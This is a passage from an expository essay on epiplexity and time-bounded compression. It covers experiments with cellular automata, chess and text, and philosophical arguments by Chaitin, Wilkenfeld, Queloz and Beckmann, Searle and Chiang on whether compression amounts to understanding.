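Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. As in prequential coding, they describe each network by the training run that produces it instead of by its weights. Training the network and running the finished network on the data both count towards the time limit. They train networks of different sizes for different lengths of time and keep the combination with the shortest total description.

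Their first method's estimate is the area under the training-loss curve and above a horizontal line at the final loss. In the earlier example of a prequential code, with five batches of a million tokens, this area was 8 million bits. The area is large only when the loss falls a long way over a long stretch of training. On coin flips the loss never falls, so the area is zero. On a simple repeating pattern the loss falls almost immediately, so the area is small.

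This estimate is only a heuristic. It subtracts the code length of the data given the final network from the code length of the data and network together. Each is an upper bound on the shortest possible description, so their difference could be too high or too low. A program of the estimated length also might not run within the time limit. The area depends on the learner too, so a badly tuned network whose loss falls slowly can give a larger area than a well-tuned one on the same data.

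*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) fully describes the second method, which gives an actual code for a network. The method uses two networks, a teacher that trains on real data and a student that trains on text it generates. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of the student and the same random seed, so they can generate the same numbered list of candidate texts. The sender uses the teacher to choose a candidate so that the chosen texts follow the teacher's distribution, and sends only the candidate's number. Both copies of the student then train on that text, and the process repeats.

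If the student already predicts as the teacher does, the sender can use the first candidate, and the message takes only a few bits. If a typical text is 1,000 times as likely under the teacher as under the student, the sender needs roughly 1,000 candidates, and the chosen candidate's number takes about ten bits plus a small overhead. In general, each message is about as long as the relative entropy between the teacher and the student. The estimate of epiplexity is the sum of these relative entropies over the training run. The receiver doesn't need the teacher, and the code doesn't include the randomness of any particular training text.

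The time needed to find a suitable candidate grows exponentially with the relative entropy, so in their experiments Qiu and colleagues draw texts directly from the teacher and calculate how long the messages would have been. The code describes the student, not the teacher, and its length never decreases, so it still counts things the student learned early and later forgot. Finzi and colleagues found that the loss-curve estimate was typically several times larger than the one from this code, but that the two methods often ranked data sets similarly.

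The code length also depends little on the number of weights. When Qiu and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to the same loss, the larger networks had shorter codes, even though the number of weights rose about a hundredfold over the range tested.

### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues used the teacher-student method to compare three kinds of data: OpenWebText, a collection of web pages; chess games from the website Lichess; and CIFAR-5M, millions of 32-by-32-pixel pictures that a generative model produced in the style of CIFAR-10. They used the same number of tokens from each, networks with up to 160 million weights, and a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

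Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. The images contained the most information in total but had the lowest epiplexity, because over 99% of their information was random, such as the exact values of pixels. Epiplexity was also a tiny fraction of the total information in text and chess. A model can therefore have a high loss on data that contains little to learn, and most of what even a well-trained language model fails to predict may be noise at that level of computation.

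Qiu and colleagues later compared text, images, random strings and repeating strings, using 5 billion tokens of each. The random and repeating strings both gave very short codes, images gave a substantially longer one, and text gave the longest. The prequential code that includes the data was about the same length for random strings, images and text, because it also encodes the noise.

Finzi and colleagues suggest that this difference helps explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks, while training on images does not. Their experiments used small pictures fed to a transformer one pixel at a time, so they are weak evidence about images in general. In a separate estimate for a trillion tokens, based on published loss trends, language again had the highest epiplexity, but replacing pixels with codes for image patches raised the images' epiplexity considerably. The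 result therefore applies to a particular combination of data, encoding and learner.

The estimate from loss trends also shows how epiplexity grows with the data. Suppose a very large network's loss after D tokens exceeds its eventual minimum by (D₀/D)^β, where D₀ and β are constants for the type of data. The area above the final loss is then

β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β).

With β = 0.28, a published value for text, ten times as much data gives about five times as much epiplexity. A smaller β means the loss falls more slowly and the network keeps learning for longer.

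### How much the number means

The proven results are much weaker than these measurements. If one-way functions exist, there are sources of n-bit data whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n. In the proof by Finzi and colleagues, a source outputs a random input followed by the value of a pseudorandom function on that input, using a fixed secret key of m bits. Any given fast program can predict well for only a negligible share of the possible keys, and there are only about 2m programs of up to log₂ m bits, so there must be a key for which none of them predicts well. The proof doesn't identify such a key, and a bound of this kind grows by only a few bits when n increases tenfold.

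The same example shows that epiplexity, like V-information, can include structure that no bounded learner will ever extract. A program that contains the secret key runs fast, and the key adds only its own length to the program, but no fast learner could find the key from the data. Estimates from training runs avoid this gap in the definition because they measure what a network did learn.

The amount of structure also doesn't indicate how relevant it is. In Pan and colleagues' experiment with 400,000 invented people, each birth date took about 15 bits. If everyone appears often enough, the shortest two-part code stores all the dates in the model, which adds about 6 million bits of epiplexity. The dates are arbitrary, and knowing them wouldn't help with any other task. Epiplexity is the length of a model, whether the model is a long list of facts or a set of laws like Kepler's, so a high value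 doesn't show that a predictor has represented the generating process in the third sense, as reusable parts.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses the same word for a second quantity, the mutual information between an agent's internal state and the hidden structure of its environment. This quantity does refer to the outside world, and it is close to the second sense of "represent", but somebody has to specify the hidden structure before calculating it.

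Other researchers have tried to use epiplexity as a training objective. In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) examine an approximation that is fast enough to compute for every batch. They construct two representations with identical scores, one that allows perfect classification on a task and one that allows only guessing. The example concerns the approximation, not epiplexity itself, but it is a clear case of the same amount of structure being useful in one form and useless in another.

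Finzi and colleagues suggested that models trained on data with more epiplexity would tend to do better on new kinds of task. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) called this largely untested in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, which shares two authors with the original paper. They trained a separate network on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between the text's estimated epiplexity and the network's average accuracy on seven tasks. With only five data points, the p-value was 0.05.

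They then selected training text by how much it was expected to raise the estimate. Networks with 1.3 billion weights averaged 43.3% accuracy on ten tasks, compared with 42.8% using the best earlier selection method and 42.2% without selection. With 124 million weights, the new method only matched the earlier one.

In another experiment, Su and colleagues trained a text generator with different rewards. Rewarding text that was easy to predict led to heavy repetition. Rewarding how much a second network learned from the latest batch alone pushed the output towards noise. A reward based on estimated epiplexity, which also accounted for earlier batches, avoided both failures. After training on the resulting text, the second network's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7. Text from a generator that had received no reward raised it to 76.0, so most of the gain didn't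 depend on epiplexity.

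## Why limited computation can make a predictor learn more than its source contains

Premise 3 is that the best model of some data is the process that made it. With unlimited computation, this is nearly right. A predictor with a program for the process can run it with every possible set of random choices, keep the runs that match the data so far, and see how they continue. This takes only slightly more code than the process. A predictor with limited computation often can't do that many runs, or even one full run, so it needs a method that takes less computation. That method may involve calculations that the process never performs, and may take far more bits to describe than the process does.

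### Working backwards from the clues

In Sutskever's example of a detective story, which Finzi and colleagues quote from a 2019 talk, the reader has to work out the murderer's name from the evidence. The author can pick the murderer first and then invent the clues, so predicting the name requires an inference that writing the story doesn't.

Log loss gives a model only a weak reason to learn this step. If there are six equally likely suspects, knowing the culprit saves 2.6 bits, while a novel of 100,000 tokens takes about 370,000 bits at 3.7 bits per token. A model can also save part of the 2.6 bits by learning genre conventions, such as that the first person the police arrest is seldom guilty.

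An author's advantage over a predictor is private memory. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) discusses programs that write a text one token at a time and can reread what they have written. With no other memory, such a program can't write a number followed by its prime factors unless factoring is easy. A program that can insert text anywhere can write the factors first and then put their product in front. Arnon and colleagues prove that a program with k bits of private memory can be replaced by one that has none but is roughly 2ᵏ times as large. A fast predictor can generate text by sampling from its own forecasts, so text that is hard to generate one token at a time without private memory is also hard to predict.

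Prediction can need more memory than generation, even when time is unlimited. Suppose a hidden machine with two states, off and on, controls a town's rain. When it is off, the day is dry, and a coin toss decides whether it switches on overnight. When it is on, a coin toss decides whether it rains, and rain switches it off. A forecaster who sees only the weather should give rain a chance of 0 on the day after rain, 1/4 after one dry day, 1/3 after two, and n/(2n + 2) after n. Each further dry day changes the forecast, so an exact predictor needs a different state for every possible number of dry days.

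*Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022) uses the term "irreducibly nonunifilar" for sources like this, which a finite machine can generate but no finite predictive machine can predict. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) compared the smallest generator with the smallest predictor for simple two-symbol sources and found that the difference was greatest when successive symbols were almost independent. In the rain example, though, the predictor's program is still short, because it needs only a counter and one formula.

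### Experiments with hidden causes

Finzi and colleagues tested whether networks learn to infer hidden causes. They generated random rows of 32 cells and applied four steps of rule 30, the automaton from the earlier experiment on data order, to each. A transformer saw the starting row with its first h cells missing and had to predict the final row. The program that made the data only applied the rule and deleted some cells.

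For each h from 0 to 5, the loss settled at about h bits, the theoretical minimum. The computation needed to get there grew exponentially with h, as we would expect if the network tried all 2ʰ ways of filling the gap and discarded those that clashed with the output cells already seen. Finzi and colleagues inferred this strategy from the loss curves, not from the networks' internal workings, and the largest case, with five missing cells, has only 32 possibilities. The estimated epiplexity, which is the length of the model in the best two-part code within the observer's compute limit, also rose with h.

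In a second experiment, each sequence came from its own random table, which listed the probabilities of the next symbol after each of eight symbols. The network received part of the table, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols. If that part included the current symbol's probabilities, the network could look them up. Otherwise, it had to estimate them by counting what had followed that symbol earlier in the sequence, much as Laplace's rule does. The generator did no counting because it always had the whole table.

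When the researchers hid the probabilities for only some symbols, the network's final loss matched that of a predictor that both looks up probabilities and counts. The network learned to look up probabilities before it learned to count. The estimated epiplexity was higher than when they hid all or none of the probabilities, because each of those cases requires only one method. A predictor with unlimited time could make about the same forecasts by averaging over every possible table, so counting describes the network's method rather than its output.

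The effect can also occur in models that don't predict from left to right. A variational autoencoder, for example, needs its encoder during training to estimate how probable each picture is, but it can generate new pictures with the decoder alone.

Finzi and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that there is no general limit on how far the structure in a bounded observer's best model can exceed the length of the program that made the data, even if the observer has more time than that program used. Their theorem about pseudorandom generators shows that a short program can create apparent randomness, not structure. Their proof that sources with growing epiplexity exist doesn't prove the conjecture either, because the program that generates such a source already contains the secret key that makes the source complex.

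### Chess games in two orders

The order of the data can also change how much a model has to infer. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 160 million parameters on chess games from Lichess. In one version, each game's moves came before the final board, so a model could work out the board by replaying the moves. In the other, the final board came first, and the model had to predict moves that would lead to it. If the final board has no queens, for example, both must be captured during the game.

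An exact forecaster's total loss would be the same in either order, but the networks had a higher loss with the board first, and the estimated epiplexity was also higher. The difference vanished at small computing budgets, probably because the networks had learned only surface patterns that both versions share. Unlike the theorem about one-way permutations, this result doesn't rest on a proof that one order is hard.

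The researchers then fine-tuned a 10-million-parameter model from each version on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. On difficult chess puzzles, the models did about equally well. When they had to judge which side was ahead, using nine categories based on scores from the chess engine Stockfish, the model trained with the board first was significantly more accurate, even though its training data had the higher loss.

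Finzi and colleagues think the harder order forced the network to represent the board in more detail. But the examples in the judging task begin with a board, like the games in the board-first version, while the puzzles consist of moves. Familiarity with the format could therefore explain part of the advantage.

*PRECOCIAL* (2026) tests transfer more broadly by comparing networks trained first on synthetic data from one of 26 programs and then on Wikipedia text. Programs whose data had more estimated epiplexity tended to give lower perplexity on Wikipedia, with a rank correlation of −0.64. The final loss on the synthetic data was almost uncorrelated with Wikipedia perplexity (−0.08). The epiplexity estimate was less useful for choosing between similar programs. In two of three automated searches for better programs, a program from partway through the search had more estimated epiplexity than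 the final program, but the final program gave lower perplexity.

### Patterns that the rules never mention

A predictor with limited computation may have to learn something new even when nothing is hidden from it. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, each cell on a grid is either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce stable blocks, blinking patterns, and gliders, which are groups of five live cells that move one cell diagonally every four steps.

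Simulating 400 steps of Conway's Game of Life on a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells takes 400 million cell updates. An observer who recognises a lone glider can predict without simulation that it will have moved 100 cells along the diagonal. To predict a crowded board, the observer also needs to know the other patterns and what happens when they collide. That knowledge takes much longer to write down than the rules, which contain no description of gliders.

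Finzi and colleagues use this to define emergence. They compare two observers, one with much more computing time than the other. A system shows emergence if the two observers' best models of a single step are about the same length, but the observer with less time has a longer best model of many steps at once, and the difference grows without limit as the board grows. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rules can destroy the patterns.

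The experiment tested transformers on rule 30 and two other elementary cellular automata. The input was a row of 64 cells, and the target was the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | fell quickly to its minimum | low | low |
| 30 | made no progress | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | fell slowly throughout | medium | high |

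The starting row determines the answer under all three rules, and the programs that apply them are almost identical. Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbour, so after 48 steps the original pattern has moved 48 places to the right. Rule 54 produces gliders that collide in regular ways, and a network can keep learning about them for a long time.

Rule 30's output is random only relative to these networks. An ordinary program can calculate it with just 3,072 cell updates, but the networks had at most nine layers to reproduce 48 steps. In the earlier experiment, which used eight steps, a transformer learned the forward calculation perfectly.

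Networks trained on rules of intermediate complexity also seem to learn something they can use on other tasks. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained a separate GPT-2 network on each of many automaton rules, froze its main layers, and retrained only the input and output layers on new tasks. Networks trained on more complex rules generally learned visual reasoning puzzles faster and predicted chess moves better, but those trained on some chaotic rules did poorly.

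Each row of an automaton depends only on the row before it, but the networks trained on more complex rules gave more attention to the last ten rows, with a correlation of 0.66 between complexity and attention. This suggests that they learned something other than the eight-entry rule, although attention shows only which rows a network reads, not how it uses them.

Structure can also remain after the details have become unpredictable. The Lorenz system is a set of three short equations in which tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. Finzi and colleagues gave a language model only 10 bits for each coordinate of the starting point and trained it to predict the system's state so far ahead that about 43 bits of information about the start had been lost. The model's loss was nearly the same with or without the starting point, but its samples still reproduced fairly well the butterfly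 shape that the system traces out in the long run. The equations imply this shape, but it is hard to see without running a long simulation.

Finzi and colleagues see a similar trade-off in game playing. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and given enough time, a short program could play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end. AlphaZero has far less time per move and uses a network with tens of millions of parameters. The computation used to train it on games against itself produced the information in those parameters.

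### When exact simulation becomes affordable

If a predictor learns about gliders because it has too little computation to simulate the rule, that knowledge should eventually become unnecessary as its computation increases. Finzi and colleagues tested this by having transformers predict the row that rule 54 produces after 64 steps. Some predicted this final row directly. Others, which they call looped, wrote out the row after every four steps, and the extra rows counted towards both their computing time and their code length.

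At lower budgets, the direct models gave the shorter total description, and their estimated epiplexity rose with computation. Past a certain budget, the looped models suddenly did better, and both the total description and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the looped models had learned to apply the rule itself, while the direct models had learned more and more patterns and collisions. Writing out only two, four or eight rows gave no advantage, presumably because each jump was still too long to simulate.

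This result comes from one automaton and a set of small networks, and the explanation is again based on code lengths, not on examining what the networks contain. A drop of this kind also requires a short exact method that the observer can run once it has enough computation. Finzi and colleagues expect that for natural data, more computation will usually reveal more structure, since nobody can predict a web page by simulating the physics of the world that produced it.

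How much an observer can learn also depends on what it already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a risk model that learns about crises from a deterministic simulator of financial markets. The model has to discover the regularities in the simulator's output. If it were given the simulator's source code, it could have much less left to learn.

These results undermine premise 3 for bounded predictors, because the best model within a computing budget need not resemble the process that made the data. Two networks could both predict rule 54 as well as their budgets allow, one with a catalogue of gliders and the other with the eight-entry rule. Similarly, the planetary models that predicted best used ellipses, although the simulation used forces. A concept found inside a trained network may therefore have played no part in producing the data, and may instead be a shortcut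 that a predictor with more time would not need. The glider catalogue is still true of the data, because gliders move as it describes, even though they are not part of the rule.

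## Whether compression is understanding

A catalogue of gliders and the eight-entry rule can both describe the same automaton briefly, but it isn't obvious whether having either one amounts to understanding it. People who link compression with understanding may be making any of three claims.

- **Evidence:** if a system compresses data about a subject well, that is a reason to think it understands the subject.
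- **Necessity:** nothing can understand a subject without being able to compress data about it.
- **Identity:** understanding a subject and compressing data about it are the same thing.

A single example of compression without understanding would refute identity. The evidence claim could survive such an example, and necessity would be untouched.

### Simple laws and short programs

In 1686 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz observed in his *Discourse on Metaphysics* that an equation can be found to fit any finite set of points, even random ones. Finding such an equation therefore doesn't show that the points follow a law. Leibniz held that a real law must also be simple, and that God had chosen the world with the simplest hypotheses and the richest phenomena. The mathematician Hermann Weyl took up the problem again in 1932 but had no good way to measure simplicity.

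In *On the intelligibility of the universe*, Chaitin (2002) measures understanding in bits. A theory is a program that calculates the observations, and its complexity is the program's length. There is always a theory that contains all the observations and prints them, but it is as long as the observations and explains nothing. A theory succeeds to the extent that it is shorter than the observations. In a 2005 lecture, *Epistemology as Information Theory*, Chaitin adds that people understood things before computers existed but couldn't measure how well, and that the degree of compression measures this. Chaitin ignores running time because simple laws can take a very long time to yield predictions.

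In the Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, Marcus Hutter argues for his compression prize by linking compression to action. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Someone who recognises a string of 1,000 digits as the start of pi can compress it and predict the next digit, and good predictions make good actions possible. But a compressor doesn't choose actions, so compression is only one part of intelligence by this definition, and Hutter combines it with a theory of planning.

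### Wilkenfeld's argument for identity

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argues in *Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) that understanding is compression. He points out that students who have just crammed for a logic exam may be able to recite a proof of 20 or 30 steps that he has never memorised. Unlike them, he can rebuild it from a few basic facts and rules. His argument has roughly four steps.

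1. People who understand a subject can produce information about it that they haven't stored.
2. How well they understand it depends on how much they can produce compared with how much they must store.
3. A short representation that yields a lot of information is a compressed form of that information.
4. So one person understands a subject better than another to the extent that they can produce more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation.

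Wilkenfeld measures the length of the representation with a two-part code. The context determines which information is useful, so the fonts in a logic textbook don't count when a teacher is assessing a student's logic.

Step 2 has the least support. Wilkenfeld argues that it would be odd to treat someone who can derive one new consequence of a theory as the equal of someone who can produce entirely new proofs. This shows that what a person can produce matters, but not that how little they store matters. The definition also doesn't clearly rank two people when one both produces and stores more. And it has to count the process that unpacks the representation as part of what is stored, because otherwise someone could move everything they had memorised into that process.

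Wilkenfeld also discusses an apparent case of understanding without compression. His six-year-old daughter understands why he came home late when he tells her that a meeting ran long, although she has only that one fact and can derive nothing more from it. He replies that his wife understands it better, because she can work out what might have delayed the meeting and how he felt. This fits the idea that more compression brings better understanding, but the daughter still has some understanding without any compression. At best, then, compression is necessary only for deeper understanding.

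### Queloz and Beckmann's argument against identity

Queloz and Beckmann start from the question of why people care about understanding at all.

1. People need to know whom to rely on and learn from. Past performance is limited evidence, since two people with the same record can differ completely in a new situation.
2. The concept of understanding helps because it picks out one cause of lasting competence, a mental model that preserves how the parts of a subject depend on one another.
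3. Such a model makes new observations less surprising, and people don't need to store separately what they can predict.
4. Understanding therefore makes compression possible. But having the model is one thing, and the shorter description that it allows is another.

Queloz and Beckmann use the example of a car engine. A new driver may know only to stop when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that a faulty thermostat can block the coolant, and so can work out which repair would help. Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding. They don't think the two are identical, but they do think understanding requires compression, even in a judge or craftsman who can't state any rules. These people handle new cases without having stored every old one in full, which suggests that they rely on something more compact.

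They also explain why human understanding tends towards a few principles. An expert has to show understanding quickly to earn trust, and a teacher has to pass it on. A system trained only for accuracy doesn't have to do either, so they expect it to reach what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complex to communicate. In 2011 Dowe and Hernández-Orallo made a related argument, that two-part codes suit cooperating agents with limited resources better than Solomonoff mixtures do. A two-part code contains one explicit model, which an agent can state to others.

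Step 2 is a hypothesis about why the concept exists, supported mainly by its fit with how people use the word. Their formula for a good model also has a difficulty. It minimises the bits for the data plus λ times the bits for the model, and they let λ vary, so a physicist might set it higher than an ethnographer. According to the contest's FAQ, only λ = 1 gives reasonable models when the choice of models is unrestricted. Suppose the shortest description of a record is 1,000 bits, of which 300 describe a model and 700 the data.

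| Model | λ = ½ | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the whole record | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 300-bit model | 850 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Solomonoff's mixture | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

Memorising wins below 1, and the all-purpose mixture wins above 1 because its own program is short. At exactly 1 the three are nearly tied, so the formula still doesn't select the 300-bit model. It can select that model only for a learner who considers a restricted range of models, as people and neural networks do. The account therefore depends on which models a learner can form, which the formula doesn't determine.

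### Compressing the notation

Gzip can shorten a physics textbook without understanding any physics. Wilkenfeld replies to such examples that his theory concerns people, who could hardly remember a proof by its repeated strings of symbols. But the stenographer's shorthand copy of Tycho Brahe's catalogue is a problem for this reply, because someone who memorised it could reproduce every planetary position from a shorter text than someone who memorised the original, and so would count as understanding the planets better on his theory.

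Queloz and Beckmann reply that gzip does detect real patterns, but they are patterns in how strings recur. The same data can be compressible because of its notation, its grammar or its subject, and we can't tell from a short file which of these the compressor used. This seems to be the better reply. It gives up the claim that compression is understanding and keeps the more limited claim that good compression is evidence of sensitivity to some structure. Further tests have to establish which structure.

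Compressing notation can also make a subject harder to grasp. Logicians can replace "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, where A↑B means that A and B are not both true. "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and "A if and only if B" takes twelve letters in Queloz and Beckmann's version. The philosopher Paul Humphreys used this in 1993 as an example of unification that doesn't improve understanding. Judged by a two-part code, the notation is also no improvement for everyday reasoning, because the shorter list of symbols makes statements longer. For someone studying logic itself, though, the discovery that one symbol is enough is an insight.

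### Searle's room and a compressed Turing test

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book for answering Chinese questions. The answers convince Chinese speakers outside, yet the person understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

If the rule book is only a list of conversations, like Block's, a defender of compression can reply that it lacks understanding because it compresses nothing. Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, proposed that a machine should pass Turing's test and also have a "concise, compressed representation of the subject domain" (quoted in Sanghi and Dowe, 2003, *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*). They argued that inductive learning, in which someone like Newton or Darwin infers a general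 theory from observations, is perhaps the most important part of intelligence, and that the best theory is the one that gives the shortest two-part message. An examiner would have to look inside the machine, since conversation alone doesn't reveal how large its representation is.

The requirement excludes few machines that anyone could build, since Shieber's calculation already rules out building a full list for even a minute of conversation. A stricter limit would exclude more, but a small program can be shallow too. Sanghi and Dowe's own program has about 960 lines and answers questions by matching keywords and trying a few standard rules, such as adding or multiplying by a constant. It averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of 100, although most of the questions had to be reformatted for it. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, and it did worst on tests that relied on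 language and general knowledge.

Compression doesn't answer Searle's own argument either, because the person could follow a compact rule book with just as little understanding. A common reply is that the person and the book together understand Chinese. Queloz and Beckmann's definition allows this, since it depends on whether a system has a suitable model, and the person is only part of the system. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and still not know what any of the words meant. Whether someone accepts that answer depends on what they think gives words their meaning, which none of these theories of compression settles.

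### A blurry JPEG

In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang published an essay in the *New Yorker* called "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web". According to Artificial Intuition's *Intelligence is Compression*, the phrase has since become a general criticism of AI. The software that opens a JPEG fills in the detail discarded by compression with plausible approximations, and Chiang suggested that ChatGPT does the same with text.

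One reply, which Chiang also considered, is that the best way to compress a lot of arithmetic is to work out its rules. Suppose a file contains a million sums of two random five-digit numbers, with their answers. Any method needs about 33 bits per line for the two numbers. A program that can add needs no more bits for the answer, while one that uses only the overall distribution of answers needs about 17 more. Storing earlier answers hardly helps, because there are 8.1 billion possible pairs and only about 60 of the million lines would repeat an earlier pair. The rules of addition therefore save about 17 million bits and take perhaps a few thousand to state.

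The reply is right about such a file, but sums like these are a tiny part of the web, so a language model can do well on average without mastering them. Learning part of the rule also saves bits. A model that can add only the last two digits saves 6.6 of the 17 bits.

Discarding detail isn't always a failure of understanding. Kepler's laws don't reproduce the measurement errors in Brahe's catalogue, and this isn't considered a flaw. The contest's FAQ notes that any lossy compressor can be made lossless by adding a table of its errors, and a language model with an arithmetic coder is lossless in much the same way. Chiang's comparison applies only to the weights, which can't reproduce most of the training text, and its strength depends on whether the lost detail matters.

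### What models lose about concepts

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this loss in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They used 1,049 items from 1970s psychology experiments, in 34 categories such as birds and furniture, with people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. They then clustered the vectors that represent these words in more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

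The clusters agreed fairly well with people's categories. At each model's best layer, agreement averaged about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The vectors matched people's judgments of typicality less well. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so a match would put the vector for "robin" closer to the one for "bird". The correlation between this closeness and people's ratings was below 0.2 for most models, though it reached 0.38 for BERT, a much smaller and older model.

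Shani and colleagues also gave each grouping a score with two parts, where lower is better. The first part is the information that an item's group gives about which item it is. For 34 groups of equal size this is log₂ 34, or 5.1 bits, compared with 10 bits if every item has its own group. The second part is the average squared distance between each item's vector and the centre of its group. The models' clusters scored better than people's categories for every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress concepts aggressively, while people keep distinctions that are statistically inefficient but useful.

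The comparison of scores is weak evidence for this. The clustering method, k-means, chooses groups that keep those distances small. People's categories have no vectors of their own, so their distances presumably come from a model's vectors. They would therefore usually score worse than the model's clusters, even if the model organised concepts much as people do. The score is also not a code length, so it doesn't measure how well a model compresses text.

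The typicality result doesn't rely on this score and is harder to dismiss, although a network may still use distinctions that don't appear in a simple comparison of two vectors. The result doesn't refute Wilkenfeld's definition, under which people understand better when they can produce more useful information, because a representation that no longer distinguishes robins from penguins yields less of it.

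### Intervention and explanation

Someone who understands a mechanism should know what would happen if they interfered with it. Passive observations can't always show this. For example, the records of the machines with one and two hidden coins don't show what gluing a coin would do.

Wilkenfeld replies that knowledge of causes is only one useful kind of information. Mathematics has no causes, yet people understand proofs, and part of understanding the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand is knowing that one of its effects was the First World War. If the context calls for predictions about glued coins, only someone who can make those predictions counts as understanding the machine. Queloz and Beckmann likewise list the ability to answer "what if" questions among the main signs of understanding.

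Both replies require the model to produce something more, and neither shows that compressing a passive record would provide it. Compression can reward causal knowledge if the data include interventions. Suppose the record continues for another 1,000 symbols after someone glues the one-coin machine's coin heads up. A forecaster with the right mechanism loses nothing on these symbols, while one who believes in the two-coin machine and keeps forecasting one half loses 1,000 bits. Language models train on many reports of experiments, repairs and mistakes, so their data aren't purely passive in this sense. But we can't tell from the models' average loss how much causal knowledge these reports supply.

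Explanation is easier to accommodate. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish having a model from conveying it, so a person can understand a subject and explain it badly. They treat good explanations as fallible evidence of understanding, because people find it hard to give them consistently without a suitable model. Good explanations are presumably weaker evidence when they come from a system trained on millions of other people's explanations.

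### Four test cases

Four cases show where the positions differ: a student who has memorised a multiplication table, a student who knows how to multiply, a physicist who can recite a law but can't apply it, and a compressor too slow to use. No author discusses all four, so several of the verdicts on them are inferred from the authors' definitions.

| Does it understand? | Chaitin | Hutter | Wilkenfeld | Queloz and Beckmann |
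|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised table | No | No | Hardly | Hardly |
| Knows the algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Law she can't apply | Only if she could program it | No | Hardly | Hardly |
| Compressor too slow to use | Yes | Only in theory | No | No |

Both students get full marks on a multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12. Listing its 144 answers takes only about 1,000 bits, and stating the algorithm takes a good part of that, so compression barely distinguishes the students. Listing the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers would take about 16 million bits, thousands of times more than the algorithm. A teacher can tell the students apart much faster by asking for 13 × 14. The necessity claim is therefore plausible only for a subject with many more cases than the ones at hand. Wilkenfeld adds that memorizing answers doesn't rule out understanding. He knows the table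 by heart and still understands multiplication, because he could also rebuild the table from addition.

The physicist has a very short description of the facts but can't derive any of them from it. The law would rate highly under Chaitin's theory of theories, but he also says that we understand something only if we can program it, which would mean that she doesn't understand the facts. By Wilkenfeld's definition, she understands a good deal if she can set up the problem for a computer and knows roughly what kind of answer to expect, even if she could never finish the calculation by hand. If she can only repeat the equation, she lacks the process that his definition requires.

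Solomonoff's predictor is the extreme case of a compressor too slow to use, since no computer can run it. If understanding is compression and running time doesn't count, this predictor understands every computable source about as well as anything could, which is hard to accept. Hutter's contest avoids the problem in practice by limiting running time. But if time counts, how much a description helps understanding depends on who is using it. An observer with little time can find the catalogue of gliders more useful than the shorter rule that produced the data.
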